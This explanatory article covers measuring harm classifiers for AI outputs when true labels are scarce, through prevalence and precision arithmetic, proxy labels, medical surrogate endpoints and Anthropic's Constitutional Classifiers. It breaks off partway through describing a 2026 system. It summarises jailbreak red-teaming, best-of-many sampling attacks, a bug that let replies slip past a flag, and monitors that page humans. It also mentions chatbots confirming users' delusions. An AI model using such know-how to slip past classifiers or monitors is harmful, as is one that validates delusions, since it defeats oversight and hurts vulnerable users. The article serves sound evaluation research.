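# Evaluating rare-event classifiers when true labels are scarce: proxy targets and metric choice

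## Why rare harms are hard to measure

A harm classifier is a program that reads the output of an AI system and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Harmful output may be working instructions for making a weapon, or a reply that assures a delusional user that the plot against him is real. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers alongside the large language model that writes the replies, and the classifier is often a language model too. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once on conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, each detecting one kind of violation.

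A flag can trigger different responses. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt mid-conversation, stop the reply or, after investigating a pattern of violations, warn or ban the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's flagship model, describes a monitor that checks the model's tool-using work inside the company and pages a human, who can stop the job. Flags are also used to count incidents. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

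### Why true labels are scarce

Measuring how often the flags are right requires knowing which outputs were harmful. The true target is the harm the evaluator wants to catch, as a careful expert with full information would label it. Harmful outputs are rare, and each label takes a qualified person's time. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed a little over 1,800 model responses, which is a lot for an expert review but still a tiny sample of what ChatGPT writes.

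Experts also disagree. The clinicians in OpenAI's project agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, compared with 50% for two people answering at random. A classifier that copied one clinician exactly would therefore look wrong to another about a quarter of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an AI agent's misconduct from its early steps, had paid annotators judge the same material. Their agreement averaged 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In cybersecurity it was 0.36, even though those annotators were required to have a background in the field.

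Privacy further limits the supply of labeled examples. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and they tested it on synthetic prompts to protect the agency's secrets and users' conversations. Transcripts also often lack the "full information" in the definition. OpenAI notes that signs of risk in sensitive conversations can be faint, scattered over many messages or mixed in with ordinary talk.

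### Four outcomes and a running example

The operator of a classifier picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every exchange that scores above it. Each decision then has one of four outcomes. A harmful exchange is a true positive if the classifier flags it and a false negative if it slips through. A harmless exchange is a false positive if the classifier flags it and a true negative otherwise. Five quantities follow:

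- **Prevalence** is the share of all exchanges that are truly harmful.
- **Recall**, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful.
- The **flag rate** is the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly.

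Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms, so recall and FPR both increase. A threshold together with its recall and FPR is called an operating point.

Take one million exchanges, of which 100 are truly harmful: a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. A classifier with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.1% sorts them like this (rounded to whole exchanges):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
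| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,090 exchanges the classifier flags, 90 are harmful, so its precision is about 8%. A reviewer has to read about twelve flagged exchanges to find a harmful one, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defences against AI-assisted impersonation, observes that a callback before a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. Similarly, a review team may find it well worth reading twelve flagged cases to find one real one, but banning twelve accounts to catch one real offender would be unacceptable.

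Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading when harms are rare. The classifier above makes 1,010 errors in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.90%. A classifier that flags nothing misses all 100 harms but scores higher, at 99.99%. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that a drug-safety monitoring tool can appear accurate but have little practical value.

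### How precision depends on prevalence

Recall and FPR each describe how the classifier treats one kind of exchange, so neither changes merely because the mix of traffic changes. Precision does. Of all exchanges, a fraction recall × prevalence are harmful and flagged, and a fraction FPR × (1 − prevalence) are harmless and flagged. Hence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

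The relation is easier to use in odds. The odds that a flagged exchange is harmful equal the odds for any exchange multiplied by the likelihood ratio, recall/FPR. In the running example, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 and the ratio is 900, which gives odds of about 0.09 to 1, or the same probability of 8% as before.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-offending, calculates that at a prevalence of 1%, the likelihood ratio (recall divided by false-positive rate) must be at least 99 for half of all flags to be correct. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it must be at least 9,999. A classifier with 90% recall would then need a false-positive rate of 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless exchanges.

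Test sets tend to hide all this, because evaluators usually build them with roughly as many harmful cases as harmless ones. Here is the precision of two classifiers, both with 90% recall, as prevalence falls:

| Prevalence | FPR 0.9% | FPR 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (balanced test set) | 99% | 99.9% |
| 8% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.01% (running example) | 1% | 8% |

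On the balanced set, 99% of the flags from the classifier with an FPR of 0.9% are right. In the running example, the same classifier flags about 9,000 harmless exchanges along with 90 harmful ones, so 99% of its flags are wrong. The two classifiers differ in precision by less than one percentage point on the balanced set, but in the running example one is eight times as precise as the other.

Low prevalence can reverse a ranking. *PreAct-Bench* scores models on a balanced set with F1, an average of precision and recall. Google's open model Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 (the ranking excludes GPT-5-mini because it had generated the data). *PreAct-Bench* also recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8%, where Gemma's fell to 35% and GPT-5.4's stayed at 100%. Gemma missed only 14% of the unethical cases, but its figures imply that it also flagged about 14% of the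 ethical ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that false positive rate would mean about 1,600 flags for each real case it caught.

Even 8% is a high estimate of the rate of harmful outputs. It comes from 2023 and 2024 datasets and is the share of user queries that were malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is different from the rate of misbehaviour by the model.

### Published prevalence figures

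Some of the few public numbers come from a post OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The last figure is the 1 in 10,000 used in the running example. The rate depends heavily on the unit, since the per-user rate is three times the per-message rate for the suicide figures and seven times for psychosis or mania. All of these figures measure signs of distress in users. Most such messages presumably get an acceptable reply, so harmful replies should be rarer still.

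Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring harm done by the model. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. In 0.076% of conversations they found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048% they found signs that the user's view of reality had actually become distorted.

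Such figures may be unreliable because classifiers produced them. An operator who estimates prevalence from the flag rate counts mostly false positives. The running example has 1,090 flags but only 100 harmful exchanges, so the flag rate overstates prevalence by a factor of about eleven. If the number of harmful exchanges doubled, flags would rise by only 8%, and a news story that got harmless users talking about weapons could easily change the count by more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. It shows that when true prevalence is 0.1%, about half the positives from a labeller with an FPR of just 0.1% are false.

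Sharma and colleagues had one Claude model screen the conversations and a stronger one grade severity. The grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn "moderate" into "severe". If the grader wrongly promoted one conversation in 2,000 to "severe", those errors alone would account for two thirds of the 0.076% graded "severe". The study's confidence intervals are narrow (0.045% to 0.052% for distortion that took hold) because they account for sampling error but not labeling errors. The study may also undercount harm, because the screening model discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations and a user who regrets acting on Claude's advice may never return to say so. For that second reason, Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. Nobody knows whether the overcounting or the undercounting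 is larger. The figures seem reasonable as orders of magnitude, somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for the more common kinds of trouble.

OpenAI attaches a similar caution to its own estimates, which it says may change materially as its methods mature.

### What random labelling buys

Experts can label exchanges drawn at random, without using the classifier to select them, but even a large sample may contain few or no rare harms. Suppose the label budget, the number of cases that experts can label, is 10,000. At five minutes each, labeling them takes more than 800 hours. With a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the sample contains one harmful exchange on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%.

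If about one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about one harmful case, which is too few to estimate recall. With one case, measured recall is either 0% or 100%. Finding 100 harmful cases would require labeling about a million exchanges, and even then a measured recall of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 83% to 94%.

A sample with no harmful cases still puts an upper bound on the true rate, p. The probability that n independent random draws contain no harmful cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

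If none of 10,000 labeled exchanges is harmful, the 95% upper bound on prevalence is about 3 in 10,000. That allows up to 300 harmful exchanges per million, three times the real number if the true prevalence is 1 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 labels without a single harmful case, and at that true prevalence, a sample of that size would contain no harmful cases only 5% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that developers may test a model on thousands of examples and then deploy it on billions of queries a day. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, one billion queries would contain about 100,000 harmful exchanges.

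The rule also applies to false positives. Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts in its synthetic test and flagged none of the benign ones. The test had hundreds of prompts, and the reported rates imply that only about a quarter were benign. Even with 300 benign prompts, finding no false positives would be consistent with a false positive rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million exchanges. The rule also assumes that the prompts are drawn at random from the traffic of interest, but these were synthetic. After deployment, the classifier did flag harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East.

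Evaluators who cannot get enough true labels make two substitutions. First, they replace the true target with a proxy target that is easier to measure, such as a grade against a written rubric, another language model's verdict, or whether an exchange came from a staged attack. Second, they report a summary number instead of the true and false positives and negatives at the threshold in use. That number is very often AUROC, the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out, so a classifier's precision can drop from 99% on the test set to 1% in deployment while its AUROC stays exactly the same.

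## Choosing a proxy target and testing whether it is valid

Five common proxy targets for harmful outputs are breach of a written policy, a score on a rubric, a dangerous topic, user reports and account bans. All of them mislabel some exchanges. Which exchanges they mislabel often matters more than how many, because a classifier can score well by making the same mistakes as the proxy.

### Five stand-ins for harm

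An AI company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. Matching an exchange to a rule is quicker than judging whether it could hurt anyone, so policy breaches make convenient labels. But companies also write rules for legal and commercial reasons, so a breach can be harmless, and a new kind of harm may break no rule. Datasets meant to test for breaches can also include requests that the policies allow. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 prompts written for an earlier study to break the policies of major AI providers. That study reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts when asked outright, and with 80% or more in some categories. These rates are high at least partly because some of the prompts don't clearly break the policies. One prompt labelled "adult content" asks for tips on using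 adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven are borderline and two are clearly allowed.

A rubric splits harm into criteria that a person or a language model can grade one at a time. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as harmful if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request and gives help that would work. By that standard, telling a would-be bomber to fill a bottle with water is harmless. This rubric suits replies that give dangerous help, but it works poorly for replies that cause harm directly. For example, assuring a delusional user that the plot against him is real gives no practical help, so a strict grader would mark it harmless.

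Topic is the easiest proxy to label, since a keyword list or a small model can pick out exchanges about explosives or suicide. Most of those exchanges will be homework, news or fiction. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, flagged harmless conversations about Middle East news. A topic list also misses harm in ordinary conversation, such as a reply confirming a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them.

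User reports depend on what people notice and object to. Someone who asked for weapon instructions and got them has no reason to complain, and a user whose delusion the chatbot confirmed may be pleased with the reply. But people may well report refusals, wrong answers and opinions they dislike.

An account ban seems like stronger evidence because somebody has usually investigated first, but it applies to the whole account, and most of a banned user's exchanges may be ordinary. Companies can also ban accounts for spam or payment fraud. If the investigation began with a flag from an existing classifier, a new classifier evaluated against bans scores higher for agreeing with the old one and lower for catching harm that the old one missed.

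### What validity requires

Medical researchers have long used proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers measure something quicker, such as cholesterol, blood pressure or tumour size. Fleming and DeMets argue in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome patients care about. This is a much stronger condition than correlation between the surrogate and that outcome, which researchers often use to justify their choice.

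The statistician Ross Prentice made this precise in 1989. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, he wanted any test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome too. Write T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment a patient receives. His main conditions are then:

- S predicts T.
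- Given S, the treatment carries no further information about T. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Checking that the surrogate S predicts the outcome T is usually easy. The condition on the treatment Z is much harder to establish, because it fails whenever the treatment affects the outcome other than through the surrogate.

The classic example of a failed proxy comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Ventricular arrhythmias, which include extra heartbeats, are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, and three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppress them effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had shown that the drugs saved lives.

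The CAST investigators gave heart-attack survivors either a drug or a placebo. They enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so by the surrogate's standard the treatment was working. They had to stop the encainide and flecainide arms early. According to the medical digest Journal Watch, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on those two drugs (8.3%), compared with 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

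CAST does not show that the drugs are dangerous for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to kinds of heart disease the trial never studied. A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total mortality by 1%. But in a Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a newer drug, cholesterol fell by 25% and total mortality by 30%.

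*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that even a perfect correlation with the true outcome does not make a surrogate valid. One of its examples uses adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer, as the surrogate. Suppose that some adenomas are "bad" and can become cancer, while the rest are "innocent", and that a drug prevents many innocent ones but causes a few bad ones. With invented numbers, say 40% of untreated patients have an adenoma and a tenth of those adenomas are bad, while 30% of treated patients have an adenoma and a fifth of those are bad. The drug reduces the share of patients with any adenoma by a quarter, but raises the share with a bad one from 4% to 6%. Within each group, cancer increases in proportion to adenomas, but the proportion differs between the groups, and a correlation measured inside one group cannot reveal that difference.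 A trial of finasteride, a drug meant to prevent prostate cancer, had a similar pattern, in which fewer men on the drug got cancer but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade.

Prentice's condition can be applied to classifiers if Z stands for the classifier that raised the flag, S for the proxy label and T for real harm. The condition then requires that, among flagged exchanges with the same proxy label, the share that is truly harmful be the same for every classifier. The proxy label "dangerous topic" fails this test if one classifier's on-topic flags are mostly homework questions and another's are mostly working recipes. Each on-topic flag would count equally for both classifiers, even though the second classifier's flags are harmful far more often.

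*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". These criteria are easier to check for classifiers than for medical treatments. A patient in a trial usually gets only one of the treatments, but any number of classifiers can score the same exchange, so one set of expert labels can test a proxy for all of them.

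### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

A proxy can also fail because it measures the true target more accurately for some people than for others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software of a type that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. It scored patients by their predicted health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

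The problem was the choice of cost as the target. Software that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would still have underrated the needs of people who could not get treatment, and anyone who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found nothing wrong.

User reports of harmful chatbot replies probably have the same flaw. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the health data, explains that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Similarly, some users are more likely than others to report a reply that harmed them. A classifier trained on reports would work best for the users who report most, and evaluating it against reports would not reveal the disparity.

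### Attack success rates and harm labels

Safety researchers often use a proxy called the attack success rate. They try to make a model misbehave and calculate the share of attempts that a judge, usually another language model, classifies as successful. They compare these rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are meaningless, either because the two rates measure different things or because they measure the intended thing badly.

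Studies of attacks on language models often define "success" differently. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, the researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own attack, which samples many replies under different settings, and 31% for a rival attack. But their attack got 392 replies to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the rival got a single reply. If a request works only 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

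These definitions matter to anyone who reuses red-team results as labels for testing a classifier. If a request counts as successful because one reply in 392 was harmful, the other 391 may be harmless, and labelling all 392 as positive would then put 391 wrong labels in the test set.

The judge is another source of error, since it may treat one model's replies more harshly than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two models truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models.

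Yang and colleagues tested whether nearly 20 scoring methods, including judges, rated harmful replies above harmless ones. For each harmful prompt, they collected four harmful replies and eight harmless ones, which included refusals, answers to an unrelated request and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide attached. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best prompted judge scored 0.750, while a version of ROUGE, an old measure that counts the words a text shares with a reference answer, scored 0.823. The comparison shows how much the judges got wrong, but ROUGE isn't a practical replacement because it requires a known harmful answer to the same request, which isn't available for real traffic.

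The judges' most persistent error was to rate replies as harmful merely because they agreed to the request. One widely used prompt tells the judge to count empty promises as safe, but the judge still gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. With another prompt, which has vague criteria and a five-point scale, the judge gave an average of 4.7 to replies that only repeated the request and 4.0 to harmful replies obtained with one kind of attack. An evaluator who used such scores as labels would reward a classifier for flagging replies that open agreeably.

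Labels that are right most of the time can still reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this happens whenever the classifiers under test are right everywhere the labeller is right, and in some other cases too. Suppose a labeller labels 90% of exchanges correctly. Classifier A is right on all of those and half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 95%, while classifier B is always right. A agrees with the labeller on 95% of exchanges, since both are right on 90% and both are wrong on 5%. B agrees on only 90%, because it disagrees with the labeller wherever the labeller is wrong.

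When harm is rare, a high agreement rate means even less, for the same reason that high accuracy does.

### How random label errors affect AUROC

AUROC copes well with one kind of label error. Let a be the share of proxy positives that are really harmless, and b the share of proxy negatives that are really harmful. Suppose also that the errors do not depend on the features of the exchange. In other words, the classifier scores a mislabelled harmless exchange just like any other harmless exchange, and a mislabelled harmful exchange like any other harmful one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that in this case:

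proxy AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

The formula comes from comparing the scores of one proxy positive and one proxy negative, each drawn at random. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are right, and the chance that the proxy positive scores higher is the true AUROC. With probability ab, both labels are wrong, and the chance is one minus the true AUROC. Otherwise, the two exchanges are both harmful or both harmless, so the chance is one half. The formula is the average of these three chances, weighted by the probability of each case.

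Suppose a proxy labels 200 exchanges in the running example as harmful, and 94 of them really are. The other 106 are harmless, so a = 0.53. The proxy misses six harmful exchanges among 999,800 negatives, so b is practically zero. At this prevalence b is always tiny, since even a proxy that missed all 100 harmful exchanges would have a b of only about 0.0001. A classifier with a true AUROC of 0.98 will therefore have a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.47, or about 0.73. It looks mediocre only because of errors in the proxy labels. An evaluator who knows a and b can invert the formula to recover the true AUROC.

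The ranking of classifiers also stays the same, because the formula shrinks every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor. A competing classifier with a true AUROC of 0.95 would measure 0.71, still behind. But the gap between the two falls from 0.03 to 0.014, so an evaluator needs more than four times as many cases to tell them apart. Menon and colleagues present evidence that few other measures are this robust to faulty labels. The main one is balanced error, the average of the false positive rate and the share of harmful cases missed. With most others, an evaluator needs some knowledge of the labels' error rates to find the best classifier.

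All of this depends on the assumption about features, which real proxies will often break. More recent theory has not removed this difficulty. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which uses imperfect labels to estimate the best AUROC any classifier could achieve, lists one limitation as its model of label errors not covering errors that vary arbitrarily from case to case.

### When label errors follow the topic

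Now suppose the proxy is "dangerous topic". Of the million exchanges in the running example, 1,000 are on the topic, including all 100 harmful ones. The proxy mislabels the other 900 as positives, so a = 0.9. It misses no harmful exchanges, so b = 0.

Three classifiers rank the exchanges differently. The topic detector scores every on-topic exchange above every off-topic one but cannot distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges within the topic. The plain harm detector puts the 100 harmful exchanges at the top and ranks everything else at random. The topic-aware harm detector also puts the harmful exchanges at the top, but ranks the other 900 on-topic exchanges next.

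| Classifier | Proxy AUROC | True AUROC | Precision when it catches all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic detector | 1.0 | 0.9995 | 10% |
| Plain harm detector | 0.55 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Topic-aware harm detector | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

The topic detector reproduces the proxy exactly, so its proxy AUROC is 1.0. Its AUROC against true harm is about 0.9995. A harmful exchange always outscores the 999,000 off-topic exchanges and outscores the 900 harmless on-topic ones half the time, which gives (999,000 + 450) / 999,900. But to catch all the harm, an operator has to flag the whole topic, and nine out of ten of those flags are wrong.

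The plain harm detector identifies harm perfectly, but its proxy AUROC is barely better than chance. A tenth of the proxy positives are harmful and outscore every proxy negative. The other nine tenths are harmless, so they outscore a proxy negative only half the time. The proxy AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An evaluator who trusted the proxy would choose the topic detector over the perfect harm detector.

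Menon and colleagues' formula predicts 0.55 for all three. This is correct for the plain harm detector, which scores the mislabelled exchanges like any other harmless exchange, but far off for the other two, which give those exchanges high scores. The formula can therefore hold for one classifier and fail for another on the same labels, which makes comparing the two on those labels unreliable.

The proxy can fail to distinguish a better detector from a worse one, even when it doesn't reverse their ranking. The topic-aware harm detector is ten times as precise as the topic detector, but their proxy AUROCs are identical.

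The example also favors the topic detector by assuming that all the harmful exchanges are on the topic. If 20 of the 100 were about something else, the detector's true AUROC would fall to about 0.90, while its proxy AUROC would still be 1.0.

### Checks an evaluator can run

Evaluators can detect many of these failures with a modest number of expert labels, starting with a random sample of the proxy positives. If experts label 100 of the 1,000 on-topic exchanges, they should find about ten harmful ones. That result gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18% for the harmful share, so a is between 0.82 and 0.95.

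The evaluator can use the same sample to check whether the errors depend on the features. This means comparing the scores of its roughly 90 harmless on-topic exchanges with those of randomly chosen off-topic exchanges, nearly all of which are also harmless. If the formula applies, the two sets of scores should be similar. The topic detector would fail this check because it would score all 90 above every off-topic exchange, so its proxy AUROC should not be trusted.

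Checking the proxy negatives is much harder. Even if experts label 10,000 off-topic exchanges and find no harm, by the rule of three there could still be about 300 harmful exchanges per million. So evaluators can estimate how much harmless material a proxy includes with fairly few labels, but not how much harm it leaves out. For that, they have to argue from what they know about the harm. It is plausible, for instance, that working instructions for a bomb nearly always mention explosives, but no list of topics would cover everything a delusional user might believe.

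Comparing classifiers only on hard cases removes the advantage of copying the proxy. In the running example, experts would label on-topic exchanges as harmful or harmless, and the evaluator would calculate AUROC on those exchanges alone. The topic detector would score 0.5 and both harm detectors 1.0. This comparison needs few expert labels because 10% of on-topic exchanges are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. A random sample of 200 on-topic exchanges would contain about 20 harmful ones, enough to measure an AUROC of 0.5 to within about 0.13.

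Yang and colleagues' benchmark follows this principle by giving every prompt both harmful and harmless replies. ShieldGemma, Google's harm classifier, got a perfect score for rating harmful replies above refusals, but only 0.150 for rating them above replies that merely repeated the request. Giving every reply the same rating would score 0.5. A classifier can do well on hard cases and still raise too many false alarms in ordinary traffic, so an evaluator needs to test both.

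Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, and the same applies to other proxies. An overall error rate can hide that the labels are good for weapons requests but poor for conversations about delusions. Evaluators should also repeat the check for each new kind of classifier, because labels that ranked keyword filters correctly may fail on a language model, much as cholesterol was a better guide to some treatments than to others.

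The evaluator can also score the classifiers against several proxies whose errors have different causes. Suppose users in the running example report ten of the harmful exchanges and 30 random harmless ones. Against these reports, all three classifiers have an AUROC of about 0.62. The large gap between the topic detector and the plain harm detector has disappeared, so the evaluator has reason to suspect that the topic labels created it.

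Agreement between proxies is reassuring only if they do not share the same errors. Two language-model judges that both label willingness as harm will agree on the wrong label. Disagreement is often more useful because it shows where to use experts' time. If the topic labels favour one classifier and the user reports do not, experts can label a random sample of the exchanges that only one classifier flags to see which one finds real harm.

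## Test sets built without natural positives

At the running example's prevalence, evaluators would have to label about a million randomly chosen exchanges to find 100 harmful ones. Evaluators of harm classifiers therefore usually make their own positives by writing dangerous requests, paying people to attack the model, or having another model generate harmful exchanges. For negatives, they take ordinary traffic and assume it is all harmless, because checking it would require the labelling they were trying to avoid.

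In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built a test set of this kind to compare low-compute detectors for requests about biological weapons. They made about 4,000 of the positives by altering a fixed list of dangerous questions in various ways. Another 2,500 were prompts that people had used to attack an earlier Anthropic system, included only if an existing output classifier judged the model's reply harmful. This excluded prompts whose harmful replies the classifier missed, which are the ones a new detector would add most by catching. The attackers had also never seen the new detectors, and the researchers warn that the results might differ once people attack the detectors directly.

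### Recall and FPR on a constructed set

When a test set contains only constructed positives, recall measures the share of those cases that the classifier catches. This equals recall on natural harm only if constructed and natural cases are equally easy to catch, and nobody can check that without natural positives.

The flag rate on ordinary traffic serves as a proxy for the false positive rate (FPR). This is a much safer substitution, because correct flags can raise the flag rate above the FPR by at most the prevalence of harmful exchanges. If a classifier flags 500 of the running example's million exchanges, the flag rate is 0.05%. The FPR is 0.041% if 90 of those flagged are harmful and 0.05% if none are, a difference that rarely matters. But the flag rate is a poor guide to precision. With 100 harmful exchanges in the traffic, the precision of those 500 flags could be anywhere from 0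 to 20%.

The substitution fails for very good classifiers. A perfect one would flag only the 100 harmful exchanges, but an evaluator who presumed all traffic harmless would count every flag as a false positive and report an FPR of 0.01%. A classifier that flagged 50 harmless exchanges and no harmful ones would appear better, at 0.005%. When the flag rate is close to the prevalence, someone has to read the flagged exchanges, though there will be few of them.

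### Rubric grading and the 2025 system

The evaluation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is among the most fully documented of this kind. The classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Language models generate their training data from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers (red-teamers) tried to get answers to ten weapons-related questions. To grade the answers, the researchers first put each question to a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse. A rubric listed the key information that this model's answers usually contained.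 A language model graded each answer the red-teamers obtained against the rubric, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer.

The rubric therefore measures harm relative to what a helpful-only model would have told the user, whether or not that answer would have helped anyone build a weapon. If the helpful-only model makes a mistake, the rubric can reward the same mistake. Sharma and colleagues report that long answers could score points just by including more material, and that the grader had difficulty distinguishing harmless background knowledge from usable help. They concluded that the evaluation appeared to be the weakest part of their system, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

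Red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the prototype (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model. One seemed to, but the researchers found that a bug had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged the reply. Counting that case as a classifier miss would therefore have been wrong.

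But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. In the running example, that would be some 440,000 refusals per million exchanges to stop at most 100 harmful ones. The researchers then trained a more practical system that covered only chemical weapons. With it, Claude refused more than 95% of automatically generated attacks of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. However, the thousands of hours of human red-teaming were all spent on the earlier prototype, so the system with the tolerable refusal rate was never tested that way.

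The 2025 work also shows why a failed attack is a poor positive. When the researchers replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the helpful-only model gave a successful answer to only about 16%, and the ordinary Claude model to about 14%. With classifiers on both prompts and replies, the figure fell to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore let through about one in 28 of the attacks that worked on ordinary Claude, which implies a recall of roughly 96%. Treating 0.5% as the miss rate would raise that estimate to 99.5%, because it would count as caught many attacks that would have failed anyway. For their automated test, Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by discarding prompts that failed to get a harmful reply from a helpful-only model.

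### The January 2026 system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put human attacks and real traffic together for the same system. They compare four designs:

- The **older design** is their own version of the 2025 system. One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply on its own.
- The **exchange classifier** reads the reply together with the prompt.
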